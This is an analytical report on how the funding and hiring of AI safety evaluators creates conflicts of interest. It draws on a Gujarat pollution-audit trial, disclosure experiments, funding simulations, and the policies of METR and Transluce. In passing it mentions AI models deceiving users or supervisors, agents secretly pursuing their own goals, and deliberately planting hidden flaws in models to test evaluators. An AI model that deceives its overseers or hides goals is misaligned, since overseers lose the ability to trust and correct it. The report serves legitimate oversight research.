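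The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly selected about half of them to follow new rules. They assigned each of these factories a random auditor, whom the factory had to accept, and paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter got about $700.

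The other factories kept the usual system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges made surprise checks at some of those factories too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
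| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit for dust and soot, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms.

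The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because water pollution fell by 0.30. A fall of that size would lower one common measure of organic waste in wastewater from an average of 191 milligrams per litre to about 130, still far above the limit of 30. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most severely, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the factories expected the regulator to act on them.

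Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would have achieved alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors were only paid more, they could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some repeat checks.

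The evidence on the accuracy bonuses is weaker because they started a year later and the researchers didn't assign them at random. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed that year.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the people who made the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

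### Funding labels and readers' trust

Most researchers can't change who funds their field, but they can disclose it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested how doctors respond to such disclosures. Of the 503 internal medicine specialists they approached, 269 took part. The doctors read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, the government agency NIH, or not at all.

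MDedge, a medical news site, reports that doctors were 32% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug when the trial summary named a company as funder than when it named no funder, and half as willing as when it named NIH. Naming a company reduced trust in rigorous trials about as much as in poor ones. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour "should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, 2012).

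Some extra doubt about rigorous company trials is reasonable, however, because the usual measures of quality don't detect the bias towards sponsors' products that Lundh and colleagues found. But the experiment can't show whether the doctors' distrust was proportionate, because the drugs were imaginary and had no true effect against which to check the doctors' judgements.

The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*. Some may have given the sceptical answers they thought a careful doctor should give.

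In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials, without telling them that the study was about funding. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 to 10. Compared with summaries that disclosed neither funding nor financial ties, the average rating was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company and 0.4 points lower when it named both the company and the authors' financial ties. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was only large enough to detect a big effect, and disclosing both could lower ratings by as much as 1.3 points. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) also found no significant effect of a company label on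 how credible Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial was.

Company funding therefore seems to lower trust most clearly when people are thinking about it. An AI evaluator can't count on people overlooking its funding, because journalists and rival researchers often think about who paid, and critics may bring it up even if the evaluator's report mentions it only in a footnote.

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises earlier work on how people see financial ties in medical research. In the few experiments it covers, disclosing company funding made people trust the researchers less and think less of the research, and larger financial conflicts reduced trust further. But conflicts of interest didn't seem to make people much less likely to enrol in a trial. People's stated views of a funder may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will work with the researchers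 it supports.

Disclosure can also reduce trust in people who took no money. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* used repeated surveys of 1,388 American adults, taken before and after the government began publishing drug companies' payments to doctors. Publication was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew that their doctor had received a payment. The study was not an experiment, so something else may have contributed. If AI safety works the same way, an evaluator that refuses company money could still lose some trust because others accept it.

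### Disclosure and advisers' honesty

Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes how the experiment worked.

The 147 participants, all students, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined six jars of money, which held $18.16 on average, and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read one adviser's suggestion and made their own guess. They earned more if their guess was accurate. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of their estimators about this incentive.

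| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

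When the researchers disclosed the conflict, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Estimators trusted them less, and the average gap between the suggestion and the guess widened by about $2.50, but this wasn't enough to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only because people tended to undervalue the jars, and individual guesses were less accurate than without disclosure. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the fall in estimators' earnings fell just short of significance.

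Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. They may also expect the estimator to discount their advice and raise the number to compensate.

The same three researchers tested the idea again with 261 people and real house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more when estimators guessed high suggested about $236,000 without disclosing this incentive and $255,000 when they disclosed it. Sah repeated the experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. There was little or no sign that disclosure changed the estimators' guesses, though the two experiments combined suggest that it cost the estimators money.

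Other experiments have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest, for example when they can build a reputation or when clients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, clients could always penalize an adviser who gave bad advice. In real life, an adviser can usually say that bad advice was an honest mistake, which it often is. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the researchers who ran that experiment acknowledged the same limitation.

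An AI evaluator is in a similar position to Cain's advisers. If it reports no sign of dangerous behaviour and the model later causes harm, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evaluator was biased, unlucky or short of time. A funding disclosure at the end of the report is therefore unlikely to keep the evaluator honest.

*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) replicated and extended the 2005 experiment. It found that disclosure could help when advisers knew only a little more than the people they advised, but did harm when advisers knew much more. Disclosure also hurt people when an adviser with a conflict gave good advice, because they discounted it anyway. People did best when they had an unbiased adviser, and disclosure worked better when they could turn to one. Readers of AI safety reports usually know far less about the model than the evaluator does, so a second evaluator without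 the conflict would probably help them more than a longer disclosure statement.

None of this is a good reason to hide a funder. These experiments compared disclosure with nondisclosure. They did not test what happens when people discover a secret payment later, as the FrontierMath contributors did.

### How AI evaluation differs

When a company chooses and pays the evaluators who test its AI, they have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. But several parts of the Gujarat reform would be harder to copy in AI evaluation.

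Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and few evaluators have the skills and security to test their unreleased models. If only three evaluators qualified, random assignment would give each one about a third of a company's audits. Evaluators would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though it could no longer pick the most lenient one.

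Access is a bigger obstacle, because AI companies mostly decide who may test an unreleased model and for how long. Gujarat could close a factory that didn't submit an audit, and factories under the new rules had to accept the auditor they were assigned. Even if an AI evaluator got all its money from a central pool, it would still need the company's goodwill to test the next model. A company might also supply a different version of the model from the one it releases, much as a factory that knew the date of its audit could run its filters only on that day.

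Repeat checks are also harder, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare with, and two honest teams could use different tests and disagree. A second team could rerun the first team's tests on the same version of the model, which would catch invented or careless results but wouldn't reveal that an evaluator had quietly left out the most worrying test.

Accuracy bonuses could backfire if evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, because they would have a reason to run the same conventional tests as everyone else. To avoid this, someone could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model, mix the copy in with the ordinary models that evaluators test, and reward evaluators for finding the flaw instead of for agreeing with each other. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar scheme, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something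 and checks whether the inspector reports it. Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, so the method would be better at exposing lazy or lenient evaluators than at proving that a model is safe.

With so few models to test, a larger share of the audits would also have to be checked. If each audit has a 20% chance of a repeat check, a team that audits 15 factories a year, the most that Gujarat allows, has less than a 4% chance of avoiding a check that year. An evaluator that tests two models a year has a 64% chance of avoiding one. To put the evaluator under the same pressure as the auditors, somebody would have to check about four-fifths of its work.

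### Pooled payment and assigned evaluators

Several proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from AI companies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for a regulator or accreditation body that chooses auditors, or for a central fund that pays them. It also suggests an oversight board, modelled partly on the one that supervises auditors of American listed companies. The board could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends early access for a group of outside auditors whom the developer did not select.

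A central fund would be the easiest of these to set up, but on its own it might not achieve much. Suppose five companies each pay $4 million a year into a fund that supports four evaluators equally, so each evaluator gets $5 million. If one company leaves over a critical report, every evaluator loses $1 million. This protects the evaluator that wrote the report from being singled out, but it gives all four a reason to keep the companies happy. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, and multi-year commitments would reduce it.

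A government or an independent board would be a safer choice to run the fund than the companies' industry body. If that body took it over, as happened with the AI Safety Fund, the companies would regain some of the influence they had given up.

Having a third party assign the auditor deals with the main problem more directly, because the company can't threaten to hire someone else. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers letting a public body appoint private auditors. This would reduce conflicts of interest and could draw on a wider range of skills than the public body has. But the extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and a delay of a few weeks would matter a lot for a test that has to finish before a model's release. Private auditors might also get less access than a government agency and need security clearances.

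A more modest approach is to let companies keep hiring evaluators, but under stricter rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that payment shouldn't depend on an audit's results, and recommends a public register of conflicts and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. These rules are sensible, especially as many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, but a fixed fee doesn't stop a company from hiring a friendlier evaluator next year. Gujarat's usual system also had rules that seemed sound, yet its auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. They had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

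*Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that independence makes auditors credible because their reputations depend on the quality of their work. That is a fair reason to expect AI evaluators to behave better than Gujarat's auditors, whose reports the regulator hardly read. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better where there are only a few auditors, but note that it has not been enough in American finance. Honesty helps an evaluator's business if governments and the public ignore reports from lenient evaluators, but leniency may help it if AI companies are the only customers.

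Gujarat's results therefore support assignment combined with repeat checks more strongly than pooled payment alone. Both approaches need guaranteed access to the models. A law could guarantee that access, or, without one, companies could promise for several years at a time to admit whichever evaluator an outside body picked. Long assignments would also suit AI, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work.

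Companies and funders could test on a small scale whether evaluators are more lenient when the company chooses them. Two teams, one chosen by the company and the other by an outside body, would evaluate the same version of a model. Both would have the same access and be required to publish their findings, so readers could check over several releases whether the company's team was consistently more lenient.

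## Models of how funding shapes a field

A sponsor can bias a whole field without changing any researcher's mind, by funding more work by researchers whose methods already suit it. Formal models show how this could happen and why some obvious remedies would make it worse. One argument that AI safety researchers should apply for government grants early uses similar reasoning. A formula from finance shows why a group with five donors may be hardly safer than a group with one.

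### Heart drugs and industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) bases its account on drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, researchers disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard looked at whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

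Drug companies funded the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should judge the drugs. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick method gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

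Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after companies began to pay him, so the money doesn't seem to have changed his views. Holman and Bruner argue that it increased his influence by allowing him to run more studies, publish more and write the textbooks.

They tested this idea in a computer simulation of 20 researchers who choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. Each researcher tries whichever treatment has looked better so far, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Researchers measure success differently, so some of them overestimate the worse treatment. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

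A company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the worse treatment appear to work more than 48% of the time. Even a small amount of this funding made the group much less likely to settle on the better treatment. Since the simulated researchers ignore who pays them, unconscious bias can't be the cause. If real sponsors behave this way, that could help explain why company-funded drug trials favour the sponsor's product despite being about as rigorous as other trials.

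### A three-round example

A simpler example, with made-up numbers, shows how the effect builds up. Suppose 100 researchers study how often AI models deceive their users. Forty use short tests, in which a model answers one question, and find deception in 10% of the tests. The other 60 give models simulated tasks that last for hours, and find deception in 30% of the tasks. Suppose the long tests are closer to real use. If each researcher publishes one paper per round, the average reported rate is 22%.

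An AI company now funds every researcher who uses short tests, and each of them publishes three papers per round instead of one. After each round, 20 researchers retire, drawn from each group in proportion to its size, and 20 newcomers arrive. Newcomers pick up methods from the papers they read, so if two-thirds of the papers use short tests, two-thirds of the newcomers will too. The table rounds to whole people.

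| Round | Researchers using short tests | Researchers using long tests | Short-test papers | Long-test papers | Average rate of deception reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 22.0% |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 135 | 55 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 15.0% |
| After the funding ends | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 19.0% |

Nobody in this example changes a method or hides a result. Most of the fall in the average comes in the first round, because the funded researchers publish more. The change in who works in the field is slower but lasts longer. When the company stops paying after the third round, the average rises only to 19%, because most of the field now uses short tests.

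The company can increase the effect through publicity. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that industrial selection gives a company more favourable results to share selectively. By the third round, this company has 150 honest short-test papers to send to journalists and politicians, instead of 40.

### What drives the result, and what would block it

The first requirement for industrial selection is that methods differ in ways that matter to the sponsor. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, industrial selection disappears if everyone measures success in the same way. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that rules on which drugs can be sold limit industry's influence by reducing the variety of methods. AI evaluation has no such rules yet. But a common standard helps only if it is good, and the drug companies in the heart case helped promote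 a bad one under the regulator's oversight. AI companies that help write testing standards could unintentionally do the same.

The sponsor must also know whom to fund. Holman and Bruner assumed that the company knew this, which Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) thought unrealistic. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* instead simulated 100 scientists and a company that had to learn from each scientist's results whether to fund them again. The company could still stop the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and this was easier the more their methods varied. But it had to make half its choices at random, because funding only its existing favourites would have committed it too early to scientists who had merely had a lucky start, and so reduced its influence.

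Another assumption is that influence depends on the number of papers. If readers of the deception research gave each method equal weight, they would get an average of 20% in every round, however many papers the company paid for, but they still wouldn't know which method was right. To find out, someone would have to try both methods on a model with a known flaw, or check the methods' predictions against how models behave after release.

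Holman and Bruner found in a simulation that using public money to counter company funding can make researchers less accurate as a group. When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, it often chose people who were productive because a company had already paid them. Accuracy improved when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging productivity.

The deception example shows why. Suppose that in the first round a government can pay for 80 more papers.

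| How the government chooses | Short-test papers | Long-test papers | Average rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government money | 120 | 60 | 16.7% |
| Only researchers with the most papers | 200 | 60 | 14.6% |
| Equal amounts to all 100 researchers | 152 | 108 | 18.3% |

A lottery would, on average, produce the result in the last row. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that a funder who chose scientists at random effectively counteracted the company, though the group took longer to agree on the truth and sometimes never did. In their simulation both funders could support as many scientists as they liked, so a real lottery with a small budget might achieve much less. They note that most practical schemes first remove weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest.

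Another advantage of lotteries over a rule that ignores company-funded work is that the agency doesn't need to know who has company money. Social media researchers often failed to declare such links, and an agency that relied on AI researchers' declarations might miss some too.

Nobody has tested whether industrial selection happens in AI safety, and its assumption that companies prefer to fund gentler tests may well be wrong. An AI company sometimes wants to find its model's faults and fix them before customers notice, so it might pay for harsher tests and improve the field's methods. The AI Safety Fund, for instance, has paid for work on detecting agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Funders could check by comparing the earlier papers of successful and unsuccessful applicants. If the successful applicants used gentler methods even before they were funded, that would be evidence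 of selection.

### Governments and philanthropists as selectors

A government usually cares more about the subject of research than about a particular result, but selection works in much the same way. In the example, short tests could be replaced with research on cyberattacks and long tests with research on deception. If a security agency triples the output of the 40 researchers who study cyberattacks, the number of deception researchers falls from 60 to 45 over three rounds. Each group still studies what it always did, so checking individual organisations for mission drift would miss the change.

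This assumes that the number of researchers stays the same. If the government's money also expanded the field by a third, there would still be 60 people working on deception. The effect therefore depends on whether public money diverts researchers or brings in new ones. The Alignment Project's grants to economists suggest that it can bring in new ones, though some of those economists might have become interested in AI anyway.

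Philanthropists also choose what to fund, and only a few people make the decisions. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that the world has perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers. A preference that most of them share could shape the field as much as a company's could. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun complains that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research. One commenter objected that work on interpretability, much of it ambitious, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. People who disagree about which research is valuable will also disagree about whether funders have distorted the field.

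### The case for applying early

One argument for seeking public money now is that the first proposals officials receive will influence what they count as AI safety research. AI safety is becoming a political issue, so governments will probably spend more on it, but many officials don't yet know what good research in the field looks like. If AI safety researchers don't apply because the forms are tedious, many of the early proposals will come from organisations that are good at winning public grants but know little about the field. Once officials have funded several projects to teach the public about AI misuse, for example, a proposal to study whether models deceive their developers will look strange to them.

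The benefits would go to later applicants as well as early ones, which could justify an application that isn't worth the trouble for the grant alone. Suppose ten teams each spend 171 hours on a proposal, as in the American survey, at $100 an hour, for a total of $171,000. If the government later spends $100 million on AI safety, the proposals would make up for their cost by redirecting only about 0.2% of it to far more useful research. The cost of applying is therefore a weak objection. It matters more whether early proposals have a lasting effect and whether it is good.

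Mission drift could make early applications harmful to the field. When a team rewrites its work to match a call for proposals, officials take this as evidence that the call was right. If a deception researcher wins a grant by proposing to test a logistics model, the agency comes to think that AI safety means testing logistics models. Supporters of early applications reply that a lead researcher can keep the project on course and that applicants can skip calls that don't fit. That works when a group can do without the grant, but a group that needs it to pay salaries will find more calls that seem to fit. Applying early therefore makes most sense for groups that already have enough money.

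Weak proposals could also hurt the field's standing. To save time, a busy researcher might leave most of the writing to somebody who knows how to win grants but is new to AI safety. Expert reviewers may spot vague methods, and if they read several such proposals, they may think less of the next good one. Submitting ten rushed applications could therefore leave the field worse off than submitting two careful ones. There is no good evidence on how often reviewers judge a field this way.

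Officials' preferences also seem unlikely to last. NSF's AI safety programme and the Alignment Project have closed to new applicants, and AI Forge's list of problems can change every six months. Ministers and presidents can change priorities faster than researchers can educate officials, and officials change jobs. On the other hand, AI Forge covers interpretability and control, so ideas from AI safety research have reached at least one military programme. But its list of problems came out of a workshop with companies and agencies, which suggests that advising officials may work better than sending them proposals.

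Early awards could matter even if officials forget them. Winners publish, train students and later review other people's proposals, so their influence could last, much as the short-test researchers kept their majority after the company left. This is the best reason to think that early applicants shape a field in the long run, but it applies only to those who win awards.

Strauss and colleagues, who think AI companies neglect bias and misinformation, could use the same argument to urge social scientists to apply before alignment researchers do. It gives everyone a reason to apply early but doesn't show whose research officials should prefer.

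Researchers who accept the argument can act on it by reviewing proposals or by answering an agency's requests for advice before it writes a call for proposals. Both take less effort than winning a grant, and both can influence what many applicants propose.

### Why five donors can be little safer than one

Organisations often seek more funders so that losing one won't ruin them. This helps less if the funders are likely to cut their grants at the same time.

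Suppose a group gets equal expected amounts from *n* funders, and each funder's grants are equally unpredictable. Variance measures how far income tends to stray from its expected level. Correlation, *r*, measures how closely any two funders' grants move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the group's average income per funder is then:

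variance for a single funder × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the group adds funders. The second term, which comes from the risk that funders share, grows towards *r*. The table gives the group's variance as a fraction of its variance with one funder.

| Number of funders | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
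| 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Having five unrelated funders instead of one reduces the variance of a group's income by 80%, but five funders with a correlation of 0.8 reduce it by only 16%. Two unrelated funders reduce the variance more than any number of funders with that correlation. Typical swings in income are proportional to the square root of the variance, so if each funder's grants usually vary by 30% from year to year, the group's income would vary by about 13% with the five unrelated funders and 27% with the five correlated ones.

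Nobody has measured how closely AI safety donors' giving rises and falls together, but there are reasons to expect a high correlation. Much of their future giving depends on the share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably fall together if investors lost faith in AI. An evaluator that takes both fees from AI companies and donations from their shareholders faces much the same risk from both. Donors who share advisers may also change their minds together about what to fund, even if their wealth is safe.

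Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, and would have guessed higher themselves. Both are guesses, but a 10% chance is high enough to plan for. Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, as well as the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, are heavily exposed to AI.

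The Next Web cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth each year, an 80% fall in the value of that wealth would cut their annual giving from $37 billion to $7.4 billion. If five such donors each gave a nonprofit $1 million and then all cut their grants in line with their wealth, the nonprofit's income from them would fall from $5 million to $1 million.

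Funders might not have to cut their grants if AI share prices fell. The OpenAI Foundation gave away so little of its wealth in 2025 that it could lose 80% of that wealth and still increase its grants. Donors who have already sold shares would also lose less. Coefficient Giving's past grants came overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, although Facebook's parent, Meta, is also an AI company. Groups whose donors hold one company's shares and plan to give most of them away soon face the greatest risk of losing funding.

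One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter much, since funding might be worth far less in a world where it happened. That could be true if shares fell because AI progress had stalled and the risks had become less urgent. But if they fell because of a serious accident, or because, as Chen suggests, the government shut down one company in favour of another, safety research would be at least as urgent as before and the remaining donors' money would be unusually valuable.

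Public money depends on taxes and politics rather than on shares in particular companies. Suppose a group has five equal funders that depend on AI companies, and the correlation between any two funders' grants is 0.8. If a government whose grants are just as unpredictable but unrelated to the others replaces one of them, the variance of the group's funding falls from 0.84 to 0.58, where 1 is the variance with a single funder. Adding five more AI-dependent donors instead would lower it only to 0.82.

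However, the government's grants may be somewhat correlated with the other funders'. Another of Chen's commenters reported that Anthropic employees expected an AI slowdown to bring down the whole economy, which would reduce tax revenue and research budgets. If the government's correlation with each of the other four funders were 0.4, the variance would be 0.71, still a clear improvement. The correlation could even be negative if an AI accident lowered the companies' share prices and led governments to spend more on safety.

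Government funding has its own risks, and agencies in the same country share many of them. After NIH announced a cap on indirect costs in 2025, three other American agencies soon announced caps too. A group with grants from NSF and DARPA may therefore be less protected against such changes than a group with one American and one European grant.

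## Policies for accepting, limiting and refusing money

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Transluce, another nonprofit that tests AI models, got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and publishes the figure. Both have signed agreements that let an AI company keep some information out of their reports, so refusing money only partly protects an evaluator's independence.

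### What METR refuses and what it accepts

Donors provide most of METR's income. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made "by or at the direction of" people who work at frontier AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts made through a foundation or a fund that follows the donor's advice, which is how rich donors often give. METR therefore couldn't accept money that an Anthropic engineer had asked such a fund to donate.

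METR takes government money from the UK AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office. AI companies also give it free tokens, which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations. METR can't pay salaries with the tokens, but without them it would have to buy tokens or do less work.

METR used to have a looser rule on donations from employees of the companies it assesses. In an earlier appeal for funds, it was open to their donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. That cap would have given little protection, since these employees could have paid for 49% of METR's budget. METR now tells potential donors that it stays independent by relying on "a wide range of independent donors".

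Refusing this money is expensive for METR. It estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It also competes for researchers with AI companies, where pay has risen sharply. By refusing gifts from Anthropic's employees, METR has turned away what may become the richest group of donors interested in its work.

Money from Anthropic employees could still reach METR indirectly. METR gets money from pooled funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy. The ban probably doesn't apply when an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, because the employee hasn't directed the gift. The ban also doesn't mention investors. On a plain reading, METR could accept $1 million from an Anthropic investor, even though it must refuse $100 from a junior engineer who owns far less of the company.

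Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks journalism nonprofits shouldn't vet donors at all. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) argues that a list of banned donors makes people wonder whether a newsroom can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse every donor not on it. METR avoids most of this problem because its ban covers every frontier AI company. An evaluator that refused OpenAI's money but took Google's would find its policy harder to justify. Tofel still urges caution about OpenAI, which has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash, far more than Microsoft or Google.

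### Transluce's conditions

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows the nonprofit to take money from AI companies and their employees and to charge companies for evaluations. Transluce refuses any money that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.

In 2025 Transluce got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It has so far received nothing directly from the companies, and it had carried out no paid evaluations when it updated its funding policy. If it carries one out, it will disclose the payment and require the company to do the same.

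Transluce promises to publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from companies and their employees. When it publishes findings about a particular model, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. This is more useful than a general list of supporters, because a reader of a report on an Anthropic model can see any relevant funding without looking for it.

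The policy has some good definitions. For example, it counts money from the OpenAI Foundation as company money. But it counts a donor as an employee only if they worked for the company when they gave. The published percentage would therefore leave out someone who leaves Anthropic in March and donates Anthropic shares in April, though their wealth depends on the company as much as before.

Transluce also sets no upper limit on how much of its revenue can come from AI companies and their employees. The 38% it received from them would have met METR's old cap, but most of that came from people at one company, Anthropic. Transluce could therefore lose nearly a third of its revenue if Anthropic's share price fell sharply or a report annoyed many Anthropic employees.

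Transluce's staff must report potential conflicts of interest. Nobody may evaluate a company's models if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. Transluce itself owns no shares in AI developers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic is nevertheless paying Accenture to evaluate it, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing one client, but the team that evaluates Anthropic might not be. It would therefore be better to measure dependence for that team than for the whole firm.

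### Control without payment

A company can influence what an evaluator publishes even without paying it. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Some editing was to be expected because the system card was Anthropic's own document, but readers can't tell which words were METR's.

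The terms were better two months later, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

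That may well be a good reason, but readers could see METR's conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence behind them, and had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR is easier to trust because it refused Anthropic's money, but the refusal doesn't let anyone check its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce staff work inside OpenAI to examine how well the company tests its models for deception and manipulation. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can reveal whether this affected its conclusions.

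OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse only with good cause. Other evaluators could easily publish similar records.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models deceived its supervisors, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. That is much better than giving them only to the managers who built the model.

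Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of four credible organisations but points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to that of employees.

Access to a company's confidential information also affects how an evaluator's staff talk about the company. The rules METR described in February 2026 allow its staff to use public information to criticise specific features of a company's safety policy. Outside official communications, staff should avoid sweeping statements about what a company has or lacks, because such statements could reveal something METR learned in confidence. The rule is sensible, but it means that some of the people who know most about AI companies have to be especially careful when discussing them.

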